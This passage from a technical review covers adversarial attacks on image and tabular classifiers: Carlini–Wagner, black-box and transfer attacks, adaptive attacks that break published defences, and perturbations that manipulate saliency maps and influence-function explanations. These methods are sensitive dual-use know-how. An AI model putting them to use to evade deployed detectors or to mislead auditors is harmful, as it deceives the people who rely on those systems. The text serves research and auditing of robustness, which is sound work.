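The penalty ℓ falls as the target class's score approaches the highest of the other classes' scores, and is zero once it exceeds them. Each update is an ordinary gradient descent step on the whole expression, and a run ends when the expression's value stops falling. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty, and an outer search repeats the descent with different values of c to find the smallest one for which the attack succeeds.

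On the curved score, with u² as the distance and max(0, S) as the penalty, c = 0.05 is too small because the minimum is at u = 0.125, where the score is still 0.19. Any c above 1/12 moves the minimum to the boundary at u = 1/6. An attacker who wants a safety margin can keep the penalty active until the target class leads by a set amount.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares both attacks with a search for counterfactual explanations. Its results imply that, on a locally linear model, the Carlini–Wagner attack with a suitable c takes the same step as DeepFool. The two attacks therefore differ mainly where the model is nonlinear or the attack is targeted.

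The attack is flexible, but it needs many runs of gradient descent for each input. It is also not always stronger than PGD. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 46.8% after 30 steps using the Carlini–Wagner loss, one percentage point higher than after 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute the gradient but may be able to estimate it. If the model returns scores, the simplest method is to change one feature at a time and compare the scores, which is how four forms were enough to recover the bank model's weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this method would need more than 3,000 queries for a single step. Practical score-based attacks use fewer queries by changing many features at once in random directions. Others do not use a gradient. The Square Attack, for example, recolours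 random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that increase the loss.

Decision-based attacks need only the label. If the attacker of the three-feature model knows that the input (0, 2, 2) has a negative label, they can find the boundary between it and (1, 2, 2) by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001, at x₁ = 0.667. Near the boundary, the attacker can also estimate the gradient's direction from labels, because small changes that raise the score give a positive label and those that lower it give a negative one. HopSkipJumpAttack, which Vassilev and colleagues list, makes this estimate by averaging the results of many such changes. The earlier Boundary Attack makes a random walk along the boundary and rejects unsuitable steps.

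A transfer attack can work even if the substitute model it relies on is quite inaccurate. A substitute with weights (2, −1, 1) would give the wrong relative influence for every feature in the example, but FGSM would produce the same perturbation because it uses only the gradient's signs. Some researchers train the substitute on the target's outputs for their queries, while others train several substitutes without querying the target.

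Transfer can fail when the two models were trained differently. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD perturbations to attack their defended CIFAR-10 network, which had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when they were computed on an independently trained copy with the same defence, and only to 86.0% when they were computed on an undefended copy.

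### Changes an attacker can make

The calculations so far assume that any feature can change by any amount, which is nearly true of pixels. In other kinds of data, restrictions can mean that an attack needs much larger changes or is impossible. If x₁ in the three-feature model were an applicant's age, checked against a passport, the attacker could change only x₂ and x₃. Their weights have sizes 1 and 0.5, so the L∞ budget would have to rise from 0.222 to 1/1.5 = 0.667. If x₃ also had to equal x₂ because both record the same quantity, raising both by 1 would lower the score by only 0.5, so the attacker would need to raise them by 2.

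Tabular data often have such links. For instance, a network traffic record may contain a total that must equal the sum of its parts. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to respect these restrictions. One, called FENCE, runs the gradient search subject to known relationships between features. The other learns the relationships from data, expresses them as logical rules, and moves each adversarial example to a point that obeys them. This last step is a projection, as in PGD, but onto the set of possible records instead of the perturbation budget.

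A malware detector computes its features from a program. The gradient may show that a feature should go down, but the attacker still has to write a program that has the lower value and does the same damage. Adding material that the program never uses is often safer than removing something it needs. If the attacker in the example could only raise features, only x₂ would be useful, and it would have to go up by 1.

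In text, there is no word halfway between two others. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for these numbers, but the point x + δ will almost never correspond to a real word. The attacker can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible swap:

change in score ≈ (numbers for the new word − numbers for the old word) · gradient

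The best swap by this estimate may reverse the meaning of the sentence, so that a different label would be correct and the attack would not count. The linear approximation can also be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping a word, so the attacker has to run the model on the new sentence to check the result.

### Adaptive evaluation

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. These two causes are easy to confuse, as in the case of defensive distillation, which retrains a network to protect it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that defensive distillation makes standard attacks fail by enlarging the scores that go into the softmax function.

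Suppose a model has two classes and the correct class's score is higher by 1. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.27, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 reduces this probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the computer may round the gradient to zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow. But the multiplication doesn't change which class the model predicts, so every adversarial example for the original model still works. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The attack then made the model predict the wrong class they had chosen for 96.4% of the handwritten digits they tried, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

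Adaptive evaluation means testing a defence with attacks designed for that defence. Suppose someone protects the three-feature model by rounding every feature to the nearest whole number before computing the score. The gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so a standard test using PGD on that gradient fails with any budget and makes the model look impossible to fool. An adaptive attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient but keeps it when checking the result. With ε = 0.6, this gives the input (0.4, 2.6, 1.4), which the defence rounds to (0, 3, 1), and the model scores the rounded input at −3.5. Rounding still helps a little, because the attacker now needs a budget of about 0.5 instead of 0.222.

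Many published defences have failed in this way. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples. The paper also reports that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated (missing or misleading) gradients, and researchers got past all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 defences that dated from 2018 to 2020, when the problem was already well known.

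A likely reason for this record is that the people who propose a defence usually test it themselves and hope the attack fails. They also can't easily know when to stop looking for a better attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends attacking the defended model directly with a powerful method and checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples transfer to it from an undefended model.

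An attacker who knows a model's gradient should do at least as well as one who uses another model's gradient, so it is a warning sign when transferred examples cause more errors. This happened in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but examples transferred from an undefended network gave an error rate of 19.6%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples have no resistance to PGD.

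Some defences against black-box attackers alter the scores that a model returns, to mislead attackers who use them to guide a search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can get past even the best of these defences, and that researchers have paid little attention to adaptive attacks in the black-box setting.

### Current robust accuracy

Most researchers now measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change one of these losses, so the trick behind defensive distillation does not work on it. The third attack, FAB, looks for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth is the Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

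In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the top model has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same model first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a slightly higher 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model that RobustBench does not list.

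*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results of 186 defended models on four benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | Budget | Average robust accuracy (Bunzel) | Model by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 53.44% (98 models) | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 76.36% (20 models) | 86.06% |
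| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 32.12% (38 models) | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 46.69% (30 models) | not tested |

The best ImageNet models do much better than the average. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised the record for accuracy under L∞ attacks by 11.4 percentage points, to about 71%, by training a very large model on a billion-image dataset.

These percentages are comparable only for the same data and budget. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each value by about 2/255. This is much less than 8/255, so the higher L2 results are expected.

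AutoAttack can also overstate robustness because it is not adapted to each defence. Bunzel gives the top CIFAR-10 result as 75.28%, for a network with a defence called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. RobustBench lists the same AutoAttack figure but ranks the model second, because an attack that works around the suppression reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse ranks first, with 73.71%, so the apparent gain from MeanSparse disappears. A similar attack on the CIFAR-100 version lowers its accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the 42.66% that RobustBench lists for the best model without MeanSparse. A more persistent search lowers the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an older defence, k-Winners-Take-All, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

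Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may never reach 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research that found that robustness improves with larger models and datasets but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that people misjudge it too, so it isn't really an adversarial example.

A high score also covers only changes within the budget, so it doesn't cover cropped pages, for example. The same paper cites an attack that reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting each image's hue and saturation while keeping its brightness.

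## How the sensitivity of an explanation is measured

To measure how sensitive an explanation is, an auditor has to decide how to quantify the difference between two explanations, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how thoroughly to search for the one that changes the explanation most.

### Three meanings of sensitivity analysis

Researchers use the term "sensitivity analysis" for three kinds of study. The oldest examines how a model's output depends on its inputs, and involves no explanation beyond that. The input gradient gives a local answer, for inputs close to one point. Sobol indices give a global answer, for a whole population of inputs. The Sobol index of a feature is the share of the variance in the score that the feature accounts for by itself:

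Sobolᵢ = Var(E[S(x) | xᵢ]) / Var(S(x))

Here E[S(x) | xᵢ] is the average score among inputs with a given value of xᵢ. Suppose the salaries of the bank's applicants have a standard deviation of €20,000, the numbers of loans and pets each have a standard deviation of 1, and the three features vary independently. Salary then accounts for 93% of the variance, and loans and pets for just under 4% each. If every applicant earned the same, salary's index would be zero, although its gradient would still be 1.0.

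The Sobol index misses effects that come only from combinations of features. If a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, each feature has a Sobol index of zero. A variant called the total index includes combinations, and it is 100% for each feature in this example.

A sensitivity analysis can also examine explanation sensitivity, which is how an explanation changes when the input changes but the model and explanation method stay the same.

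Other studies keep the input fixed as well and vary the settings of the explanation method. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives the number of samples in LIME and the baseline in integrated gradients as examples, and notes that users have no clear guidelines for choosing them. Changing the method itself can also have a large effect. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions.

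LIME normally draws new random samples each time it runs, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. A difference between its attributions for x and x + δ can therefore come from the change in input, the new samples, or both. Running LIME several times on the unchanged x shows how much the attributions vary from sampling alone.

### Comparing two attributions

Suppose a model has four features. An auditor adds a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1, the prediction stays the same, and the attribution changes from

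a = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05)

to

a′ = (0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0.15)

The table gives the usual ways to compare them.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | ‖a′ − a‖ = √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) | 0.32 |
| Relative distance | ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖ | 0.52 |
| Top-1 overlap | Share of the single most important feature that both have in common | 0% |
| Top-2 overlap | The same for the two most important features | 100% |
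| Top-3 overlap | The same for the three most important features | 67% |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the change in the rank of feature i and n is the number of features | 0.60 |
| Kendall's τ | (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs | 0.33 |
| Pearson's r | Correlation between the values themselves | 0.57 |

An auditor could report total disagreement by choosing k = 1 or total agreement by choosing k = 2. Correlations depend less on a single choice, but they still need a threshold. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use a rule of thumb that two attributions are consistent if Pearson's r is above 0.6 and inconsistent if it is below 0.4, though they say the right thresholds depend on the application. The example's correlation falls between these thresholds.

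Distances and rankings can also give opposite results. Doubling every value in a would give an L2 distance of 0.60, nearly twice the distance in the example, but the overlaps and correlations would all show perfect agreement. A user who looks only at which features matter most would see no change. One remedy is to scale every attribution to length 1 before measuring distances.

Rankings are less suitable for images. Thousands of pixels may have attributions close to zero, and tiny changes can reorder them. A thin highlighted line that moves sideways by one pixel may no longer overlap the original, although a viewer would hardly notice. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that ranking measures can penalise changes in an attribution unfairly.

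### Measures for all nearby inputs

A comparison with one altered input says little about the others nearby. Let g(x) be the attribution for the input x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a radius r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

This definition lets x′ be any point within the radius, including inputs that could never occur. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, compare x only with real data points z that lie within the radius and for which the model gives the same output:

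max D(g(x), g(z)) over all z in the dataset with ρ(x, z) ≤ r and f(z) = f(x)

D can be any distance between attributions, and ρ any distance between inputs. Bhatt and colleagues also define an average version, which weights each neighbour by a probability distribution centred on x. The condition f(z) = f(x) concerns the model's prediction, not the true label, so a neighbour z still counts if the model is wrong about both x and z. A bank with many past applicants could find plenty of neighbours for a typical application form, but a hospital may have no two scans close enough to compare.

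Yeh and colleagues' definition doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, and even random noise can change it. Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. An auditor who doesn't check whether the predicted label changed will count some successful evasions as unstable explanations. Kiourti and colleagues use a stricter check and compare only inputs with similar scores for the predicted class.

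The local Lipschitz estimate takes into account how far the input moved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define it as

L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The pair of attributions above gives a ratio of 0.32 / 0.1 = 3.2, and L(x) is the highest such ratio near x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a version that uses only real data points. They applied it to the COMPAS dataset of criminal records because its features are categories, and small numerical changes to a category have little meaning.

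If the explanation is the gradient, the Lipschitz estimate measures how much the score curves. The score S(u) = 1 − 8u + 12u², used earlier to show how FGSM can overshoot, has the gradient −8 + 24u. Moving u by up to 0.1 from 0 changes this gradient by at most 2.4, so the max-sensitivity is 2.4. The Lipschitz estimate is 24, which is the second derivative of S.

Max-sensitivity is at most the radius times the Lipschitz estimate, but it can be finite when the Lipschitz estimate is infinite. The earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.999 and 0 at x = 1.001, which gives a ratio of 1/0.002 = 500. Two points ten times closer together give a ratio of 5,000, and there is no upper limit, while the max-sensitivity is 1. Piecewise-linear networks have such corners throughout, which is partly why Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity.

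All these measures give a perfect result to an explanation that never changes, such as one that always lists salary first. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair max-sensitivity with a measure of unfaithfulness called infidelity. For random perturbations I that are large enough to matter, it compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the actual change:

infidelity = average of (Σᵢ Iᵢ · gᵢ(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²

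The gradient of a linear model has zero infidelity, whereas an arbitrary constant list usually does badly.

### Searching for the largest change

No auditor can check every point within a radius, so every reported maximum depends on a search. Auditors usually draw random points and keep the largest change in the explanation. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 for each image, with an L∞ radius of 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8/255. They scaled the attributions to length 1, so two orthogonal attributions would be about 1.41 apart. On ImageNet, the average max-sensitivity was 1.16 for gradient times input and 0.93 for integrated gradients. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses only 20 points for each input, although one of its datasets has 1,776 features.

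Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for large changes in explanations using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next point to test. They allowed 200 evaluations for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. In one case, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 before the photograph was altered and 0.7307 afterwards, yet the saliency map looked very different. They found LIME and SHAP generally less stable than gradient-based methods, even though the search had fewer attempts to find a large change for them.

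A gradient search works like projected gradient descent, but maximizes the difference between the explanations of the original and perturbed inputs instead of the loss. It needs white-box access to the model and the explanation method, and an explanation whose derivative is informative. If the explanation is the gradient of a piecewise linear network, it is constant within each piece, so its derivative is zero and gives the search no direction. Researchers therefore replace the network's corners with smooth curves during the search. Gradient search is harder to apply to LIME because LIME's explanations are not differentiable.

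Evolutionary search needs only the model's outputs and the explanations. Huang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that works as follows.

1. Create 1,000 random perturbed inputs within the allowed distance.
2. Give each one a fitness equal to the change in its explanation, with a minus sign if the prediction has changed.
3. Choose parents at random, favouring those with higher fitness.
4. Combine pairs of parents by swapping half of their features, and alter some features of the offspring at random.
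5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 500 rounds.

They compared this search with random sampling, using 500,000 samples for each method and averaging the results over 100 test images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Dataset | Max-sensitivity, random sampling | Max-sensitivity, genetic search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
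| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

The genetic search maximised the mean squared difference between explanations, so a search aimed directly at max-sensitivity might widen the gap with random sampling. For the local Lipschitz estimate, the genetic search found values 5 to 18 times larger than random sampling did.

Random sampling does badly because large changes in an explanation can be extremely rare. Huang and colleagues estimated the probability that a random point keeps the prediction but has an explanation whose Pearson correlation with the original is below 0.4. Averaged over 100 images on a logarithmic scale, this probability was about 1 in 48 for MNIST, 1 in 120 million for CIFAR-10 and 1 in 2.4 billion for CelebA. At the CIFAR-10 rate, 500,000 random samples would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one such point. In a smaller CIFAR-10 test,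 however, the probability was about 45%, so a handful of samples would have been enough to find one.

Huang and colleagues estimated such small probabilities with subset simulation, which keeps the 10% of samples whose explanations changed most, generates new samples from these, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.1, so five rounds reach 1 in 100,000. In one MNIST test, this took 15,000 samples, whereas plain random sampling would have needed 11.3 million for the same precision.

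Published values based on 20 or 50 random points therefore probably understate the worst case by more than the table suggests. They might still be useful for comparing explanation methods if the error were similar for each, but the ratio varies too much between datasets for an auditor to assume this. A comparison by sampled max-sensitivity may partly reflect how easily random sampling finds the points where each method's explanation changes most.

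Sampling is more suitable when the concern is camera noise or a typing error, because the average change, or the probability of a large one, is then more relevant than a maximum that nobody will reach by accident. The average and the maximum can lead to different conclusions, since a method's explanations may be stable for nearly every neighbouring input but change greatly for one that only an attacker would find.

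Even the genetic search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, so failing to find a large change does not prove that an explanation is stable. The search can also require many model queries. If LIME needs 1,000 queries for each explanation, a search through 500,000 perturbed inputs needs 500 million queries for a single image.

### An evasion attack as the test

An evasion attack can also test an explanation directly. If an explanation has found the features that matter, an attacker who can change only those features should find it easy to flip the label. An attacker who can change only the others should find it hard. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turn this idea into a measure called Robustness-S. For a set of features S,

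Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

The set S contains the features with the highest attributions. Since there is no obvious number of features to include, Hsieh and colleagues start with the most important one, add the rest in order, and plot the size of the smallest successful attack at each step. They score the explanation by the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better. They also repeat the test with the important features held fixed and the others attacked, in which case a larger area is better.

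For example, the linear model S(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1 has a score of 1 at the input (1, 2, 2), so the smallest L2 attack on a set of features has size 1 divided by the length of the gradient with respect to those features.

| Order of importance | Attack on top feature | Attack on top two | Attack on all three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (from the gradient) | 0.333 | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.64 |
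| x₃, x₂, x₁ (reversed) | 2.000 | 0.894 | 0.312 | 2.05 |

For the reverse test, holding x₁ fixed raises the smallest attack to 0.894, while holding x₃ fixed leaves it at 0.316.

Hsieh and colleagues wanted to avoid a bias in older tests, which "remove" features by replacing them with a fixed value such as black. Turning a pixel black is a large change if the pixel is bright and no change if it is already black, so these tests favour explanations that highlight bright pixels. An explanation could leave out a dark dog and still score well. Small adversarial perturbations avoid this bias because they don't require a replacement value.

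Robustness-S tests faithfulness rather than comparing the explanations of two inputs. Kiourti and colleagues discuss it among measures of attribution robustness, but a stable explanation can score badly on it and an unstable one can score well. Its values also depend on how easy the model is to fool, so they can rank explanation methods for the same model but not across models. Finding the exact minimum perturbation is impractical for large networks, so Hsieh and colleagues get an upper bound using projected gradient descent, setting the perturbation to zero outside S at every step. If misleading gradients make the attack fail, a good explanation will look like a bad one.

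On 100 ImageNet images, the plain gradient had an area of 45.5, integrated gradients 46.3, a random ranking 56.1 and SHAP 60.0. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient does well because it uses no baseline. Another likely reason is that the attack also follows the gradient. For a linear model and the L2 norm, no ranking can do better than ranking features by the size of their gradient.

The best result, 44.0, came from Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues designed to optimise Robustness-S. It builds a set of important features one at a time, each time adding the feature expected to help the attack most in combination with others. Kiourti and colleagues object that Robustness-S is a biased way to compare methods, because Greedy-AS is bound to do well on it. EVA has the same advantage. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022),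 which proposes EVA, shows that it is optimal for Robustness-S from a certain point on, if there is a single closest adversarial example, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same result. Once the set includes every feature that the smallest attack changes, adding more features can't make the attack smaller.

Hsieh and colleagues also tested Greedy-AS on two older measures, insertion and deletion. Insertion tracks the model's score as the most important features are added to an otherwise random input, and deletion tracks it as those features are replaced with random values. Greedy-AS had the best insertion result on all three datasets and the best deletion result on two. On the third, ImageNet, SHAP did much better on deletion, with an area under the curve of 143 against 220 for Greedy-AS (lower is better).

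This is only a partial answer, because Hsieh and colleagues say that optimising Robustness-S roughly amounts to optimising a lower bound on insertion and deletion, so the older measures are not an independent check. They also suspect that SHAP did best on ImageNet by picking out pixels that are easy to attack but mean nothing to a person. The same concern applies to any measure that rewards a method for finding easily attacked pixels. However, the model may well rely on those pixels, and an explanation that highlights them would then be faithful even though people would find it odd.

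*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises the further problem that perturbed inputs may not resemble the data the model was trained on. This problem affects both Robustness-S and tests that remove features, although small perturbations at least stay close to the original input.

### Evaluations and toolkits in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations suggest that results for one dataset or model poorly predict results for another. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), Tan divided images into patches and hid random combinations of them, using 5,000 masks for each image. Tan recorded how much each mask changed the prediction and the explanation. The final measure is the Spearman correlation between the patches' effects on the prediction and their effects on the explanation.

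Most methods had an average correlation above 0.6 on MNIST. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network from layer to layer, fell from 0.61 on MNIST to −0.01 on CIFAR-10, no better than a random explanation. DeepLift, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, had the highest correlation on CIFAR-10, at 0.35. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, had a correlation of 0.05. With a larger network and ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM was among the best methods and DeepLift among the worst. Each dataset had its own network, so the differences between datasets could come from the images, the network or both.

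Tan also had 21 people rate the ImageNet explanations, and their preferences broadly matched the measure. But people can rate only how convincing an explanation looks, so this is weak evidence that the measure detects faithful ones. The measure also does not assess stability. If hiding a patch completely changes both the prediction and the explanation, the two changes agree perfectly, even though the explanation is very sensitive. Because the masks are random and hide large parts of the image, the results do not show what a small, deliberately chosen perturbation would do.

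Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, on 32 tabular datasets. They separated inputs that every model classified correctly from inputs that every model got wrong, and found that better predictions did not always come with better explanations. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to matter more. An auditor therefore can't assume that an accurate model's explanations are reliable.

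Many evaluations now rely on toolkits. Quantus, one of the most extensive, sorts its measures into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic measures (*Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, 2025). Pereira and colleagues counted the robustness measures in five toolkits.

| Toolkit | Robustness measures |
|---|---|
| Quantus | 4 |
| Captum | 1 |
| LEAF | 1 |
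| AIX360 | 0 |
| TorchRay | 0 |

A standard toolkit such as Quantus makes results easier to compare, but researchers can also tune explanation methods to score well on its measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus both to choose the network layer and formula for each explanation method and to score the final explanations on measures including max-sensitivity. It uses separate images for the two steps, which guards against overfitting to particular images, but the chosen settings could still suit the measures more than the users.

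A toolkit may measure sensitivity at random points rather than search for the worst case. *Captum* (2020) describes a library that includes infidelity and max-sensitivity, and that divides max-sensitivity by the length of the original attribution. Later versions also include the evasion attacks FGSM and PGD, but these try to change the prediction. The max-sensitivity function samples random points by default, so an auditor who wants something closer to the worst case has to write a search and supply it as the function that chooses the points.

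## Inputs that keep the prediction and change the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, appear to have carried out the first explanation attack on neural networks. They describe it as a constrained search for the perturbation that changes the explanation most but keeps the predicted label:

maximise D(g(x), g(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = f(x)

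Here g is the explanation, f is the predicted label and D is the distance between two explanations.

### The first attack

Ghorbani and colleagues scale each saliency map so that its values are positive and sum to 1, so an attack cannot succeed just by making every value larger. Their search follows the gradient of D, so D has to change smoothly. Top-k overlap is unsuitable because it changes only when a pixel enters or leaves the top k. They use smoother quantities instead, which give three variants of the attack. The targeted variant comes from a later version of the paper.

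| Variant | What the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The fall in the total importance of the k pixels that mattered most originally |
| Mass-center | The distance that the map's centre of mass moves |
| Targeted | The total importance of a region the attacker chooses |

A change that is large under one variant can be small under another. Suppose a row of five pixels has importances (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0), which puts its centre of mass at position 3.1. Changing them to (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0) cuts the top pixel's importance from 0.7 to 0.2 but moves the centre by only half a pixel. Changing the original importances to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0) moves the centre by 1.4 pixels, which a viewer is more likely to notice.

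The search works like projected gradient descent. The attacker takes 300 steps of half a brightness level (out of 255) in the direction that increases D. These steps don't constrain the predicted label, so at the end the attacker discards the images whose label changed and keeps the one with the largest D among the rest.

In a piecewise linear network, this search needs smoothed corners, because the second derivatives are otherwise zero. The corners come from ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. During the search, Ghorbani and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

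softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

With a large β, the softplus curve stays close to the ReLU. Its second derivative is nonzero and peaks at β/4 where the ReLU has its corner, so the search has a gradient to follow. The perturbations found this way also work against the original ReLU network.

### Results on saliency maps

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. As a baseline, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random.

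Even with random changes, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 at ε = 8, for all three explanation methods. The top-k and mass-center attacks reduced this overlap and the rank correlation much further, by similar amounts. They changed the maps significantly even at ε = 2. In the three examples at the start of the paper, the network's confidence in its prediction rose while the saliency map became meaningless.

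Two maps with an overlap of 30% are still much more alike than unrelated maps, which would share only about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels because SqueezeNet's input has about 50,000. The random changes mostly rearranged small groups of pixels and left the map's overall shape intact. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the movement of the centre of mass best matched their own impression of the maps, and the mass-center attack moved it the most. Noise alone can therefore mislead a user who relies on individual pixels. It is unlikely to mislead a user who looks at the general area of a highlight, but an attacker can.

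Integrated gradients were the most stable of the three methods, under both random changes and attacks. The maps for CIFAR-10 images were harder to change than those for ImageNet images. Ghorbani and colleagues expected this because CIFAR-10 images have far fewer pixels, but they also used a different network for each dataset.

### Explanations that point to training examples

Some explanations list training examples instead of input features. An influence function estimates how the loss on an input x would change if a training example z counted for more during training:

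influence = −∇L(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradients in this formula are with respect to the network's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Only the first factor depends on x. An attacker can therefore compute how each pixel affects the influence of a chosen training example and change every pixel in one step, as in FGSM.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a network that told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. They had retrained only its last layer, on 1,000 photographs. They attacked 200 test images, each time trying to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. With ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas random changes of about the same size left a rank correlation of 0.8.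 In one case the network recognised a sunflower both before and after the attack, with more confidence after, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

The attack on influence functions takes only one step, so an iterative search might change the explanations more. The result also shows that the problem extends beyond explanations that highlight pixels.

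### Copying a chosen explanation

A doctor might distrust a saliency map that has turned into noise. A map that points clearly to the wrong place is more dangerous, and Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how to produce one. The attacker chooses a target map t and minimises

‖g(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

where F is the list of the network's outputs for all classes and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term shrinks as the explanation approaches the target. The second is a stricter condition than keeping the label, because it penalises a change in any class's output.

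The expression has no term for the size of the perturbation. The search starts at the original image and takes small steps. Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the images still looked the same. During the search they replaced ReLUs with softplus, usually raising its β from 10 to 100 as the search went on, and they tested the final images on the original network.

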